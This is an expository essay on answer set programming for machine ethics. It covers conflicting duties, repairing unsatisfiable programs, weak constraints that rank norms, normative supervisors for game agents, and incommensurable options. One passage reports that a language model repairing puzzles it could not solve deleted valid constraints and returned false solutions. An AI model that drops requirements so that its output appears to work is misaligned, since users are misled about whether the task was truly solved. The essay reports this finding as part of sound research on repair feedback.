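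A program with no answer set is also dangerous for an agent that relies on cautious reasoning. *An XAI View on Explainable ASP* (Eiter, Geibinger and Saribatur, 2026), a survey of methods for explaining answer set programs, describes a standard way to test whether a statement is in every answer set, which is to add a constraint that forbids the statement and check whether the program becomes unsatisfiable. If the program was already unsatisfiable, every statement passes. A robot lifeguard that did whatever passed the test would find support for saving Ann, saving Ben and pushing both of them underwater. Wright says that we can infer "nothing (or everything)" from such a program.

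The safer choice is clearly *nothing*. *Interpolable Formulas in Equilibrium Logic and Answer Set Programming* (2014) recommends a consequence relation that is non-trivial for every consistent theory, which would prevent the explosion for a program like `p :- not p`. In classical logic that rule means that p is true, so it is consistent even though it has no answer set. But the lifeguard's hard constraints contradict each other in classical logic too, so this consequence relation wouldn't help her.

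### Finding the clash

To tell a dilemma from a typing error, one needs to know which parts of the program clash. A common tool is a minimal unsatisfiable set, a group of constraints that can't all hold but would be satisfiable if any one of them were gone. Sarkar finds one by deletion: remove each constraint in turn, and put it back if the rest has an answer set. Suppose the lifeguard's program also requires a red cap:

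```
{save(ann); save(ben); wear(red)}.
```

| Constraint | Without it, is there an answer set? | Keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| `:- not save(ann).` | yes, she saves Ben | yes |
| `:- not save(ben).` | yes, she saves Ann | yes |
| `:- save(ann), save(ben).` | yes, she saves both | yes |
| `:- not wear(red).` | no | no |

The three remaining constraints are the ones that clash. With the misspelled name, only the constraint about `save(anne)` would remain, which makes the error easy to spot. If the cause were an odd loop elsewhere in the program, removing constraints would never produce an answer set, so the procedure would discard all of them. An empty result therefore means that the fault lies outside the constraints.

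This procedure is reliable for hard constraints because deleting one never removes an answer set, but deleting an ordinary rule can. For example, the program with the fact `p` and the rule `p :- not p` has the answer set {p}, but it has no answer set if the fact is deleted.

Sarkar tested whether this information helps language models repair the programs they write. The test used 77 puzzles on topics such as seating and scheduling, 14 of which had no solution. When told only that there was no answer set, the weaker of two models returned false solutions to 11 of the 14, typically by deleting a valid constraint. When shown the clashing constraints, it returned only one false solution. The stronger model returned none with either kind of feedback.

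These were puzzles, but the same temptation arises with moral problems. Deleting the duty to Ben would make the lifeguard's program satisfiable, but the output would not show that the duty had been there.

In one of Sarkar's schedules, the model had made a requirement stricter than it was in the text, and it used the list of conflicting constraints to find the mistake. In another puzzle, it had to color four mutually adjacent regions with three colors. The constraints were all correct, but the task was impossible. The solver gave the same result in both cases, and only comparing the constraints with the original text could distinguish them. For the lifeguard, the constraints would have to be compared with what morality requires, and people disagree about that.

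Eiter and colleagues note that it is unclear how to present a list of clashing rules to a non-expert. They suggest looking for a hidden fact that explains the failure, such as the four mutually adjacent regions. For the lifeguard, that fact would be that she can reach only one swimmer.

### Repairing the program

A minimal correction set is a group of constraints whose removal restores an answer set, with none removed unnecessarily. According to *Optimal Correction Sets for Provable Redress of Contestable Causal Discovery* (2026), these sets are exactly the minimal sets that contain at least one constraint from every clash. The lifeguard's program has three such repairs: dropping the duty to Ann, the duty to Ben, or the limit on whom she can reach. Dropping the limit would restore an answer set in which she does the impossible, so the programmer has to protect physical facts from repair.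 The other two repairs bring back the choice between Ann and Ben. If the pool's rules also required the gate to be both open and shut, and the limit were protected, there would be four minimal repairs, each dropping one duty to a swimmer and one rule about the gate.

Instead of dropping a duty, the programmer can let the program assume that the lifeguard violates it:

```
duty(ann). duty(ben).
{save(ann); save(ben)}.
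violated(X) :- duty(X), not save(X).
:- save(ann), save(ben).
```

This program has three answer sets. In one she saves Ann and violates her duty to Ben, in another she saves Ben and violates her duty to Ann, and in the third she stands by and violates both. Unlike the correction sets, this repair leaves both duties in place and shows which she violates. But it puts standing by on the same level as the two rescues. Hatschka and colleagues' weak constraints address this by penalizing violations. If both duties carry the same penalty, standing by has twice the penalty of either rescue, so only the rescues are optimal.

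Amendola and colleagues instead change the definition of a solution. For programs without an answer set, they compute semi-stable and semi-equilibrium models, which may contain statements that are assumed without being derived. The rule `p :- not p` then has a model in which p is assumed. This prevents a stray loop about the radio from leaving the whole program without a solution. The approach is less useful for the lifeguard, because the assumptions in a semi-equilibrium model must still satisfy the constraints, and no assumption lets her save both swimmers.

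### Is the fault in the rules?

All these repairs assume that the program should still return a result when duties conflict. The opposing view is that duties can't conflict, so an empty result means there is a mistake in the rules. Its most famous defender is Kant, who argues for it in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (6:224, which Wright misprints as 7:224). For Kant, a duty makes an act practically necessary. Two opposed acts can't both be necessary at the same time, so if one is a duty, the other is contrary to duty.

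Wright's reconstruction of the argument relies on the principles that if you ought to do each of two things, you ought to do both, and that "ought" implies "can". Someone who believes in moral dilemmas can therefore reply by denying one of these principles.

Kant does allow conflicts between the grounds of obligation, which are the reasons for thinking that one has a duty. On this view, the lifeguard has a ground for saving Ann and a ground for saving Ben, and a programmer who writes both as hard constraints wrongly treats grounds as duties. `UNSATISFIABLE` is then the correct output for a badly written program. This view doesn't settle which duty the lifeguard has, but if the two grounds are equally strong, the natural candidate is a duty to save one or the other.

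Ganascia wants to find such mistakes in advance, and proposes that an acceptable system of ethical rules should always allow at least one decision and that this should be provable from the form of the rules. Ganascia suggests local stratification as an example of a suitable form. A program is locally stratified if one can assign a level to every individual statement, such as `in_danger(ann)`, so that in each rule the head is at least as high as everything in the body and strictly higher than anything that follows `not`. The solver can then work upward from the lowest level, and when it reaches a `not`, it has already determined whether the statement after it is true.

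The lifeguard's program with mutual exceptions passes this test, with `in_danger` on level 0 and `save` on level 1. The pair `p :- not q` and `q :- not p` fails because p and q would each have to be on a higher level than the other.

A locally stratified program without choice rules, disjunctions or constraints has exactly one answer set. This guarantee is stronger than Ganascia needs, since it excludes every program whose answer sets represent different options, including the one for the caps. It doesn't apply to Ganascia's own Kantian program, which gets its alternatives from disjunctions. A stratified program can still represent options as labels within its single answer set, as Berreby and colleagues do.

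But a program can have an answer set without giving a decision. The program with mutual exceptions is stratified, and its answer set gives the lifeguard no guidance. The program that forbids all three of her options is also stratified, since it doesn't use `not`, so both programs would pass Ganascia's test.

Another problem is that adding a constraint can leave a program with no answer set even when its other rules are stratified. Ganascia's requirement for a harmonious society, for example, ends with `:- not ideal_world`. Suppose everyone has adopted the maxim of lying. The rules about trust, with the misprint corrected, are stratified and have one answer set, in which nobody can trust anyone. The constraint eliminates that answer set, which is the verdict Ganascia wants on lying.

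A looser test would suit the proposal better. *Better Paracoherent Answer Sets with Less Resources* (2019) uses the known result that a program has an answer set if no cycle of dependencies between its statements contains an odd number of negations. The pair `p :- not q` and `q :- not p` forms a cycle with two negations, so it passes and keeps both of its answer sets. The rule `p :- not p` fails because its cycle has one negation. A computer can run this test in time proportional to the number of dependencies.

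However, a hard constraint is itself shorthand for an odd loop, as Gupta and colleagues explain, so no program with hard constraints passes. This excludes the most natural way of writing the lifeguard's job:

```
{save(X)} :- in_danger(X).
:- in_danger(X), not save(X).
:- save(X), save(Y), X != Y.
```

If only Ann is in danger, this program has one answer set, in which the lifeguard saves her. If Ben is in danger too, it has none. The rules are the same in both cases, and they work whenever at most one swimmer needs help. Kant would conclude that "save everyone in danger" was never exactly the lifeguard's duty. Someone who believes in moral dilemmas can accept the rule unchanged and attribute the conflict to the bad luck of two people drowning at once.

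## Ranking duties with weak constraints

A programmer can keep the rule "save everyone in danger" and still get an answer set when two people are drowning. It takes a change to one line of the lifeguard's program, from a hard constraint to a weak one:

```
{save(X)} :- in_danger(X).
:- save(X), save(Y), X != Y.
:~ in_danger(X), not save(X). [1@1,X]
```

The symbol `:~` marks a weak constraint, which an answer set may violate for a penalty. In the square brackets, the number before `@` is the weight, the number after it is the level, and X stands for the swimmer. If only Ann is in danger, the lifeguard saves her in the best answer set, which has a penalty of 0. If Ben is in danger too, saving either swimmer is optimal with a penalty of 1, while saving nobody has a penalty of 2.

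### How the solver compares costs

An answer set violates a weak constraint if it satisfies the constraint's body. Let penalty(S, l) be the total weight of the weak constraints that answer set S violates at level l. S is better than another answer set T if S has the lower penalty at the highest level where their penalties differ. An answer set is optimal if no other is better.

Hatschka (2022), in *Representing Normative Reasoning in Answer Set Programming Using Weak Constraints*, describes the same comparison as a series of filters. One keeps the answer sets with the lowest cost at the highest level, then the cheapest of those at the next level, and so on down. (The formal definition in the thesis accidentally reverses the inequality.)

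Suppose Ann is in trouble at the far end of the pool. The lifeguard can run along the edge, which breaks a pool rule; swim through a children's lesson, which breaks a stricter rule; or wait, which leaves Ann to drown.

```
1 {run; swim; wait} 1.
:~ wait. [1@2]
:~ run. [2@1]
:~ swim. [5@1]
```

| Answer set | Cost at level 2 | Cost at level 1 |
|---|---|---|
| {run} | 0 | 2 |
| {swim} | 0 | 5 |
| {wait} | 1 | 0 |

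Waiting has the lowest total penalty and none at level 1, but the solver compares level 2 first and rules it out there. Running has a lower penalty than swimming at level 1, so {run} is the only optimal answer set.

The widely used solver clingo also accepts this as a single statement:

```
#minimize {1@2 : wait; 2@1 : run; 5@1 : swim}.
```

The numbers have the same meaning as before, and clingo treats the two forms alike. A `#maximize` statement reverses the sign of the weights.

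Weak constraints only rank answer sets. If the rules and hard constraints leave none, adding weak constraints won't produce one. If several answer sets are equally optimal, clingo by default stops after finding one of them and proving that none is better. A user who doesn't ask for all the optimal answer sets might therefore see only the rescue of Ann and conclude that rescuing her was required.

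### Whether numbers count

When an answer set violates several weak constraints, clingo collects the contents of their brackets, throws out duplicates, and only then adds up the weights. This is why the lifeguard's program needs the X. Without it, the violation involving Ann and the violation involving Ben both produce `1@1`, and clingo charges for them once:

| The lifeguard saves | Cost with `[1@1,X]` | Cost with `[1@1]` |
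|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 |
| nobody | 2 | 1 |

With the shorter bracket, standing by ranks equally with a rescue. The same happens if the programmer writes the two duties on separate lines, because clingo removes duplicates across the whole program.

In the bystander case, the bracket determines whether five deaths are worse than one. Number the people on the main track from 1 to 5 and the man on the side track 6:

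```
1 {throw_switch; watch} 1.
dies(1..5) :- watch.
dies(6) :- throw_switch.
:~ dies(X). [1@1,X]
```

Watching has a penalty of 5 and throwing the switch has a penalty of 1. With `[1@1]`, both have a penalty of 1, because the penalty then depends only on whether anybody dies. Somebody might want this second version, since the philosopher John Taurek argued in 1977 that the numbers should not count in choices of this kind, but a programmer could also get it by forgetting two characters. DLV, an older solver whose brackets contain only a weight and a level, adds a penalty for every violated instance of a constraint, so copying a line from DLV to clingo can change the verdict about Hank.

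Adam and Eiter (2025), in *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning*, print a line with this problem. Their game, Gardener, has an agent crossing a grid and killing any plant it steps on. With T for the time, C for the column and R for the row, the penalty is:

```
:~ player(T,C,R), plant(C,R). [1@2]
```

They describe the constraint as a penalty of 1 whenever the agent is on a cell with a plant. But in clingo, which they use, a path over five plants gets the same penalty as a path over one. Writing `[1@2,T]` would apply the penalty for each step on a plant. Their experiments used more elaborate penalties, so the problem may be only in the printed excerpt.

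### A common core for norms

Weak constraints can penalize acts directly, as in these examples. Hatschka and colleagues use them differently, because they also want the program to work out which acts are obligatory. They developed their method on deontic paradoxes, which are standard examples where deontic logic gives strange results, and all their programs share a group of rules that they call the common core. In clingo's notation, and without some auxiliary statements about events and impossible acts, it is:

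```
ob(X) | -ob(X) :- act(X).
fb(X) | -fb(X) :- act(X).
do(X) | -do(X) :- act(X).
:- ob(X), fb(X).
:- ob(X), -do(X).
:- fb(X), do(X).
:~ ob(X). [1@1,ob,X]
:~ fb(X). [1@1,fb,X]
```

The symbol `|` means "or". For each act under consideration, the program guesses whether it is obligatory, whether it is forbidden, and whether the agent does it. That gives eight combinations, of which the hard constraints leave four:

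| Obligatory | Forbidden | Agent does it | Cost at level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | yes | 1 |
| no | yes | no | 1 |
| no | no | yes | 0 |
| no | no | no | 0 |

The weak constraints attach a small penalty to every obligation and prohibition, so that none appears in an optimal answer set without a reason. If no norm mentions an act, the optimal answer sets are the two in which the act is neither obligatory nor forbidden.

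A norm is a weak constraint at a higher level. The duty to mail a letter becomes:

```
:~ -ob(mail). [1@2,mail]
```

An answer set now incurs a penalty of 1 at level 2 if mailing the letter is not obligatory. This is worse than the penalty of 1 at level 1 for making it obligatory. The double negative is easy to get wrong. An example in Hatschka's thesis lacks the minus sign and so penalizes the duty it should create.

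No answer set of the common core contains an obligation that the agent breaks. If the agent leaves the letter on the table, mailing it is not obligatory in that answer set, and the violation appears only as a penalty. Hatschka explains that an act is obligatory only if it belongs to the best way of acting under all the norms together, and that less important duties lapse when they conflict with more important ones.

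The letter comes from Ross's paradox. By the principle of inheritance, a duty to mail a letter implies a duty to mail it or burn it, and the agent could apparently fulfill that second duty by burning the letter. The program avoids this paradox. With `act(mail)` and `act(burn)`, it has two optimal answer sets, and in both of them mailing is obligatory and burning is not. The sets differ only in whether the agent also burns the letter.

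Hatschka and colleagues wrote their programs for DLV and remark that the approach transfers easily to other solvers. It does if the programmer adds names to the brackets. If the last two lines of the core ended in `[1@1]`, the duty to mail the letter would already incur the only penalty at level 1, and further obligations would add nothing to it. There would then be four optimal answer sets, and in one of them the agent ought to burn the letter.

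### From norms to weak constraints

Given the common core, the method has five steps:

1. Decide what type of norm each one is.
2. Work out which acts the agent cannot combine.
3. Write each norm as a weak constraint, with a level and a weight.
4. Add a hard constraint for each impossible combination of acts.
5. Add the remaining facts, such as which acts are under consideration, or that running involves moving.

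Hatschka and colleagues distinguish six types. The brackets are omitted here:

| Type | Example | Weak constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | mail the letter | `:~ -ob(mail).` |
| Conditional | wear a suit to a formal event | `:~ -ob(suit), formal.` |
| Either-or | bring dessert or salad | `:~ -ob(dessert), -ob(salad).` |
| All-or-nothing | carry your license and registration | `:~ not both.` |
| With an exception | don't eat with your fingers, unless it's asparagus | `:~ -fb(fingers), not asparagus.` |
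| Contrary-to-duty | if there is a fence, it must be white | `:~ do(fence), -ob(white).` |

The all-or-nothing norm also needs a rule, `both :- ob(license), ob(registration)`. The norm suits cases where fulfilling half the duty is worth nothing. If half is better than none, the programmer writes two regular duties instead.

The either-or norm produces some answer sets with `ob(dessert)` and others with `ob(salad)`. According to Hatschka, neither is really a duty. Each optimal answer set is an "ethically optimal" way to act, and the agent may pick any of them. This again treats answer sets as permissible options, but after the ranking.

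The fence shows what costs add to the methods for contrary-to-duty obligations that use only hard constraints. Suppose the ban on fences and the duty to have a white one each have weight 1 at level 2:

```
act(fence). act(white).
:~ -fb(fence). [1@2,fence]
:~ do(fence), -ob(white). [1@2,white]
```

| The owner has | Lowest cost at level 2 |
|---|---|
| no fence | 0 |
| a white fence | 1 |
| a fence of another color | 2 |

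The order is intuitive, and Gupta and colleagues' program for gentle killing could not show it. But the labels are less satisfactory than the costs. Once there is a fence, the answer set contains `-fb(fence)`, because the core does not allow an act to be both forbidden and performed. Someone who reads only the labels would conclude that the fence is not forbidden.

### Choosing levels and weights

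To assign levels, Hatschka and colleagues draw a graph with an arrow from each duty to every duty it outranks. Duties with no outgoing arrows get level 2, since the common core already uses level 1. They then delete these duties from the graph, give level 3 to the duties that now have no outgoing arrows, and repeat with the next level until no duties are left. The procedure works as long as the arrows don't form a circle.

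Hatschka's thesis applies it to eight duties of a driver. Making way for an ambulance outranks stopping at a red light and giving first aid. Both of these outrank keeping traffic moving, and first aid also outranks driving straight to the police to report damage. The result is:

| Level | Duties |
|---|---|
| 4 | make way for an ambulance |
| 3 | stop at a red light; give first aid |
| 2 | keep traffic moving; report damage; cause no damage; have suitable tires in winter; carry your papers |

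In one of the thesis's tests, the driver comes upon a medical emergency while an ambulance approaches from behind. Every optimal answer set contains the duty to move aside, and none contains the duty to give first aid. Hatschka wanted this result because the ambulance crew can give better first aid. The procedure also ranks moving aside for the ambulance above causing no damage, although nobody compared the two.

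Philosophers call this kind of order a lexical ranking, since no number of violations at a lower level can outweigh one at a higher level. If several lesser duties together should be able to match a greater one, all of them, including the greater one, must be on the same level, with weights representing their relative importance. For instance, if three equally important duties together matter as much as a fourth, each of the three gets weight k and the fourth gets 3k.

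Weights are easy to choose badly. Hatschka considers three duties with weights 1, 2 and 3, where the third is incompatible with both of the others. Breaking the third duty carries a penalty of 3, but so does breaking the other two, so the options tie. A programmer who numbered the duties in order of importance may not have intended this. Raising the highest weight to 4 would break the tie, but adding another duty of weight 1 that conflicts with the third would bring it back.

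A programmer can also put duties on the same scale as the agent's own goals. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2017) does this with an earlier answer set program that plans the response to an earthquake. Running a hospital earns 25 points, and failing to stop the water supply after somebody detects poison loses 10. If the agent could run the hospital only by breaking this norm, it would break it, for a net gain of 15. If the norm were on a higher priority level than the goal, the agent would give up the hospital. Neither result is right in general, so the programmer has to decide for each case whether to weigh the norm against the goal or rank it above the goal.

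### Plato's dilemma

Deontic logicians use the name "Plato's dilemma" for a modern counterpart to Plato's case of the borrowed weapon. You have promised to meet a friend for dinner, but your child has to go to the hospital at once. One duty clearly overrides the other in both cases, so the dilemma is a good test of a ranking of duties.

Both duties are regular except that the duty to help depends on there being an emergency. You can't do both, and helping gets the higher level. Added to the common core, the program is:

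```
act(meet). act(help).
emergency.
:- do(meet), do(help).
:~ -ob(help), emergency. [1@3,help]
:~ -ob(meet). [1@2,meet]
```

The common core allows four combinations for each act, which makes 16 for the two together. The hard constraint removes the four in which you do both, and leaves 12 answer sets:

| Helping your child | Meeting your friend | Level 3 | Level 2 | Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
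| obligatory | neither obligatory nor forbidden | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| obligatory | forbidden | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| neither obligatory nor forbidden | obligatory | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| forbidden | obligatory | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| not obligatory (8 answer sets) | not obligatory | 1 | 1 | 0 to 2 |

At level 3, only the two answer sets in which helping is obligatory incur no penalty. Both incur a penalty of 1 at level 2, since you can't keep your promise in either. At level 1, the one in which the dinner is also forbidden incurs a higher penalty, because no norm requires that prohibition. That leaves one answer set, in which you ought to help your child and you do.

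If the programmer deletes the fact `emergency`, the constraint at level 3 no longer applies, and the optimal answer set is the one in which you ought to meet your friend. The programmer therefore doesn't have to rewrite the norms when circumstances change.

Hatschka and colleagues describe the desired outcome as one in which the parent violates the duty to meet the friend. But the answer set contains `-ob(meet)`, which means there is no such duty. Only the penalty of 1 at level 2 would support a parent's belief that the friend is owed an apology.

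### The Pac-Man test

In 2023, Hatschka and colleagues tested their method on the video game Pac-Man. The player eats pellets in a maze while avoiding two ghosts, one blue and one orange. After eating a large pellet, the player can also eat the ghosts for extra points. An agent learned to play through reinforcement learning over 250 training games. A separate module, the normative supervisor, then checked the possible moves at every step and let the agent choose only among those that complied with the norms, or among the least bad ones if none did.

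Emery Neufeld and others built the original supervisor, which used defeasible deontic logic, a logic for norms with exceptions. Hatschka and colleagues replaced the reasoning part with an answer set program and tested the new version on 1,000 games from the same starting position. Under the "vegan" norms Pac-Man may not eat any ghost, and under the "vegetarian" norms he may eat only the orange one. Hatschka and colleagues also added "weak vegan" norms, under which he must never eat the blue ghost, must not eat the orange one unless he has already eaten a ghost, and must stop for one move after eating one.

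Pac-Man eats any scared ghost he runs into, so the program must forbid moves. Moving toward a scared ghost right next to him is worst, at level 4. Moving toward one that is two squares away or around a corner is at level 3, and standing still beside one is at level 2. A hard constraint prevents the program from forbidding all five options, so if Pac-Man is trapped, the program drops the least important prohibition.

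| Norms | Supervisor | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts per game | Orange ghosts per game | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | deontic logic | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.023 | 0.020 | 10.1 s |
| Vegan | answer sets | 91.2% | 1,217 | 0.013 | 0.018 | 6.7 s |
| Vegetarian | deontic logic | 94.0% | 1,414 | 0.010 | 0.790 | 9.8 s |
| Vegetarian | answer sets | 90.6% | 1,366 | 0.001 | 0.788 | 6.5 s |
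| Weak vegan | answer sets | 89.9% | 1,204 | 0.002 | 0.043 | 6.7 s |

The answer set program was about a third faster than the older supervisor. Under the vegan norms, the other differences could be due to chance. Over 1,000 games, Pac-Man ate 31 ghosts with the new supervisor and 43 with the old one. The trade-off is clearer under the vegetarian norms, where he ate one blue ghost instead of ten but won 34 fewer games. Hatschka and colleagues think this is because he would rather lose the game by running into the dangerous orange ghost than eat the scared blue one. This is to be expected, since the norms rank above everything the agent has learned and do not include staying alive. These comparisons call for some caution because the figures for the older supervisor come from its developers' own report.

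The test also showed how long such programs get. In the version given in full in the thesis, "don't eat the blue ghost" takes 32 weak constraints, and the vegan norms need another 32 for the orange ghost. The programmer had to work out every position from which Pac-Man might eat a ghost on the next move. Hatschka and colleagues expect more trouble with duties to maintain a state of affairs, such as making sure a child stays dry, which may require keeping the child indoors before it starts to rain.

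### Later systems

Adam and Eiter's emergency planner addresses this last problem by looking several moves ahead. It is for trained agents that are given a new norm, such as the ban on killing plants in Gardener. Retraining takes time, so in the meantime an answer set program plans the next few steps. In the program printed in the paper, avoiding violations is at level 2 and following the agent's learned preferences is at level 1. But for the experiments, Adam and Eiter put both on one scale and gave the norms more weight, so that the agent would not get stuck when every plan violated a norm.

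The agent killed far fewer plants and ate far fewer ghosts when it planned ahead. On a large grid with 1,000 plants, it killed 11.2 plants per game without the planner, 6.0 when it planned one step ahead, and 2.7 when it planned six. In a Pac-Man maze with four ghosts and the vegan norms, it ate 2.28 ghosts per game without the planner, 0.09 with one step, and 0.03 with six. It won 81% of these games without the planner, 78% with one step, and 88% with six, so most of the loss from obeying the norm seems to come from planning too few steps ahead, at least in this game. The average planning time in Pac-Man stayed within 54 milliseconds.

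Gardener also has frogs, and weak constraints need more care there because the frogs move unpredictably. A plan is safe only if no possible movement of the frogs leads to a violation. To check this, the program uses a technique that adds all the frogs' possible moves to the answer set once it finds that the plan is safe. A weak constraint about dead frogs would then count deaths that never happen. Adam and Eiter instead let the program mark a time step as `bad`, which exempts that step from the check, and penalize each marked step.

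Other recent work moves the ranking out of the logic program or combines it with learning. Schmitt (2025), in *Deontic Challenges Combined with ASP Planning*, combines reinforcement learning with an answer set planner in a game about crossing a frozen lake, with conflicting norms and duties that arise when a norm is violated. AIhub's *IJCAI2025 distinguished paper combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025) presents a method that treats each norm as a separate objective during training and ranks the objectives. An earlier version used trial and error to find penalties that resolved conflicts, and required retraining whenever the norms changed. With a supervisor like the one in the Pac-Man test, changing the order only requires editing the priority levels.

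*Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld 2024) improves the techniques for using the supervisor, so the 2023 comparison was with an early version. *Normative Narrator* (Neufeld and van Berkel 2026) rebuilds the supervisor with deolingo, the solver for deontic programs, and adds explanations of why the agent chose one action over another. In the example, a taxi has to deliver a passenger but must go somewhere safe if there is a hurricane. Without the supervisor, the taxi failed to head for safety about seven times per episode. With it, the taxi never failed to do so, but it delivered only 55% of its passengers instead of 98% because it spent so much time waiting in safe places.

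This supervisor chooses between actions by counting the norms that each one violates, not by using levels. It keeps the actions with the fewest violations. It compares the values behind the norms, with safety ahead of doing one's job, only if several actions tie and all of them violate something. This would work in Plato's dilemma, because each option violates one norm and safety breaks the tie. But if you had also promised to bring the cake, going to the hospital would violate two norms and going to dinner only one, so the supervisor would discard the hospital option before comparing any values. Under Hatschka and colleagues' levels, you would still take your child to the hospital. To get the same result from the newer supervisor, a programmer would have to cancel the promises in an emergency, as the taxi program does with the duty to be at the destination.

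## What ranking does to a dilemma

Levels work well in Plato's dilemma, where one duty clearly overrides the other. When neither duty overrides the other, the solver may still return only one side of the conflict, sometimes for reasons unrelated to either duty.

### A promise that settles the student's dilemma

Suppose Sartre's student has also promised to spend the year working on a friend's farm. He can stay with his mother, join the fight or go to the farm, but he can do only one of these. The programmer is sure that the student's duty to his mother outranks the promise, but has no view on how joining the fight compares with either.

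Under Hatschka and colleagues' procedure, the promise and the duty to join both go to level 2, because neither outranks anything. The duty to his mother goes to level 3, because it outranks the promise. With the penalties placed directly on acts to keep the program short, this becomes:

```
1 {stay; join; farm} 1.
:~ not stay. [1@3,stay]
:~ not join. [1@2,join]
:~ not farm. [1@2,farm]
```

| Answer set | Cost at level 3 | Cost at level 2 |
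|---|---|---|
| {stay} | 0 | 2 |
| {join} | 1 | 1 |
| {farm} | 1 | 1 |

The only optimal answer set is {stay}, so staying beats joining although nobody ranked the two against each other. Without the promise, both duties would be at level 2 and the answer sets would tie. The student would have to join if the programmer had instead ranked joining above the promise and left the duty to his mother unranked. Whether he goes to war therefore depends on which duty is ranked above the promise, even though he breaks the promise either way.

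Changing the numbers wouldn't help. To avoid ranking {join} against the other two options, the programmer would have to give it the same costs as both {stay} and {farm}. But then {stay} and {farm} would have the same costs as each other, and the program would lose the one ranking the programmer was sure of.

Hatschka and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes all duties comparable. This caused no problems in their examples, but they think some systems of norms may need solutions that are "inherently incomparable". Wright's objection to programmers who rank duties is even stronger here, because this programmer never meant to rank joining.

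### A tie is not incomparability

Giving two duties the same level and weight, as in the lifeguard's program, might seem to leave them unranked. But suppose that to reach Ann she has to leave a gate open, which breaks a minor pool rule:

```
1 {save(ann); save(ben)} 1.
:~ not save(ann). [1@2,ann]
:~ not save(ben). [1@2,ben]
:~ save(ann). [1@1,gate]
```

Both rescues carry a penalty of 1 at level 2, but saving Ann carries another penalty of 1 at level 1 because of the gate. The only optimal answer set is now {save(ben)}, so Ann drowns.

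Some people will accept this for two strangers because they think even a trivial reason is better than none. It is harder to accept for Sartre's student. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, imagines that the student could contribute a little more to the fight than he had thought. Joining would then be slightly better than before, but he still wouldn't prefer it to staying.

This is an example of the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives its general form, in which A+ is a slightly better version of A:

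1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. So A and B are not equally good either, because if they were, A+ would be better than B.

Many philosophers call such options incommensurable. Joseph Raz used the example of someone who could become a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and a small improvement to the legal career doesn't make it the better one.

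No program with weak constraints can satisfy the first three steps together. If two answer sets tie, adding a penalty to either one breaks the tie, however small the penalty and whatever its level. A programmer can test a tie by adding a trivial penalty to one answer set and asking whether the people whose values the program should represent would now prefer the other. If they wouldn't, the tie misrepresents their view.

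Forced choices cause a similar problem when researchers collect human preferences to train AI systems. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that people usually have to prefer one of two alternatives and cannot answer that the two are incomparable. One day the student might pick joining over staying, and the next day he might pick staying over the improved version of joining. Someone who took both answers at face value would infer that he prefers joining to the improved version, and would call him irrational.

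Some philosophers reject the small-improvement argument because they think one option is better but we can't tell which. Others appeal to vagueness and say it can be indeterminate whether one career is better than another, just as it can be indeterminate whether a man is bald. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, accepts that neither option is better and that they aren't equal, but argues that they are still comparable because they stand in a fourth relation, being "on a par".

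Chang compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. A small difference between neighbors shouldn't turn comparability into incomparability, so Michelangelo is comparable with Mozart too.

Of these replies, only the appeal to ignorance gives the lifeguard's program much support. If she has no idea which rescue is better, the gate is the only relevant difference she knows about. But if the rescues are on a par, or it is indeterminate which is better, the gate need not make saving Ben the right choice.

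### Preferences that leave options unranked

*A General Framework for Preferences in Answer Set Programming* (Brewka, Delgrande and colleagues, 2024) describes asprin, a system in which programmers can define their own orderings of answer sets. An answer set is preferred if no other is strictly better, so two preferred answer sets may be unranked relative to each other. Asprin can express ordinary weak constraints as a special case.

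An ordinary constraint can't compare two answer sets, so asprin uses a separate program that receives the statements of one answer set under the label `holds` and those of another under `holds'`. That program has an answer set only if the first is better. The system starts from any answer set, looks for a better one, and repeats this until there is none.

One of its built-in types, `poset`, takes a list of things worth having and a partial order on them. Like Horty's ranking of default rules, the order may leave some pairs unranked. The student's case becomes:

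```
1 {stay; join; farm} 1.
#preference(duties,poset){stay; join; farm; stay >> farm}.
#optimize(duties).
```

One answer set is better than another only if it fulfills a duty that the other doesn't. For each duty that only the other set fulfills, the better set must also fulfill a higher-ranked duty that the other doesn't.

| Comparison | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| {stay} and {farm} | {stay} is better | staying outranks the farm |
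| {stay} and {join} | unranked | neither duty outranks the other |
| {join} and {farm} | unranked | neither duty outranks the other |

The preferred answer sets are {stay} and {join}. The student shouldn't go to the farm, because staying is better, but the promise no longer determines whether he should stay with his mother or join the war.

The lifeguard's choice also remains a dilemma when one option becomes slightly better. If the programmer lists both rescues and a shut gate, and ranks each rescue above the gate, both rescues remain preferred because neither saving Ben nor shutting the gate outranks saving Ann.

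This result would be wrong for two caps if the lifeguard is indifferent between them and one is slightly cheaper. She should buy the cheaper one, but asprin won't rank it above the other if the programmer lists each cap separately. The programmer has to list "wear a cap" as a single item instead. So asprin can represent both equality and incomparability, but the programmer has to know which one applies.

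Another type, `pareto`, combines several orderings. One answer set is better than another if it is at least as good on every ordering and better on at least one. With a separate ordering for each of the student's duties, all three options are preferred, because each is best on one ordering. In Plato's dilemma, the same approach would make the dinner as acceptable as the hospital.

Wang makes the same point with a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Neither option is better in every respect, so a Pareto comparison eliminates neither, though nobody would find the choice hard. Wang adds that the method can't distinguish incommensurable options from equal ones. It is usually used to remove bad options before somebody chooses. One study that Wang discusses simulated hundreds of policies for allocating donated livers, discarded those that did worse on some measures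 and no better on any, and left the choice among the rest to policymakers.

Logic programs with ordered disjunction put the ranking into the rules themselves. A rule such as `a × b` means "a if possible, otherwise b". As *Preferred Answer Sets for Ordered Logic Programs* explains, the solver first finds the answer sets and then orders them by how well they satisfy the rules. The student's three options need two rules, one for his duties at home and one for the war:

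```
stay × farm × neither.
join × dont_join.
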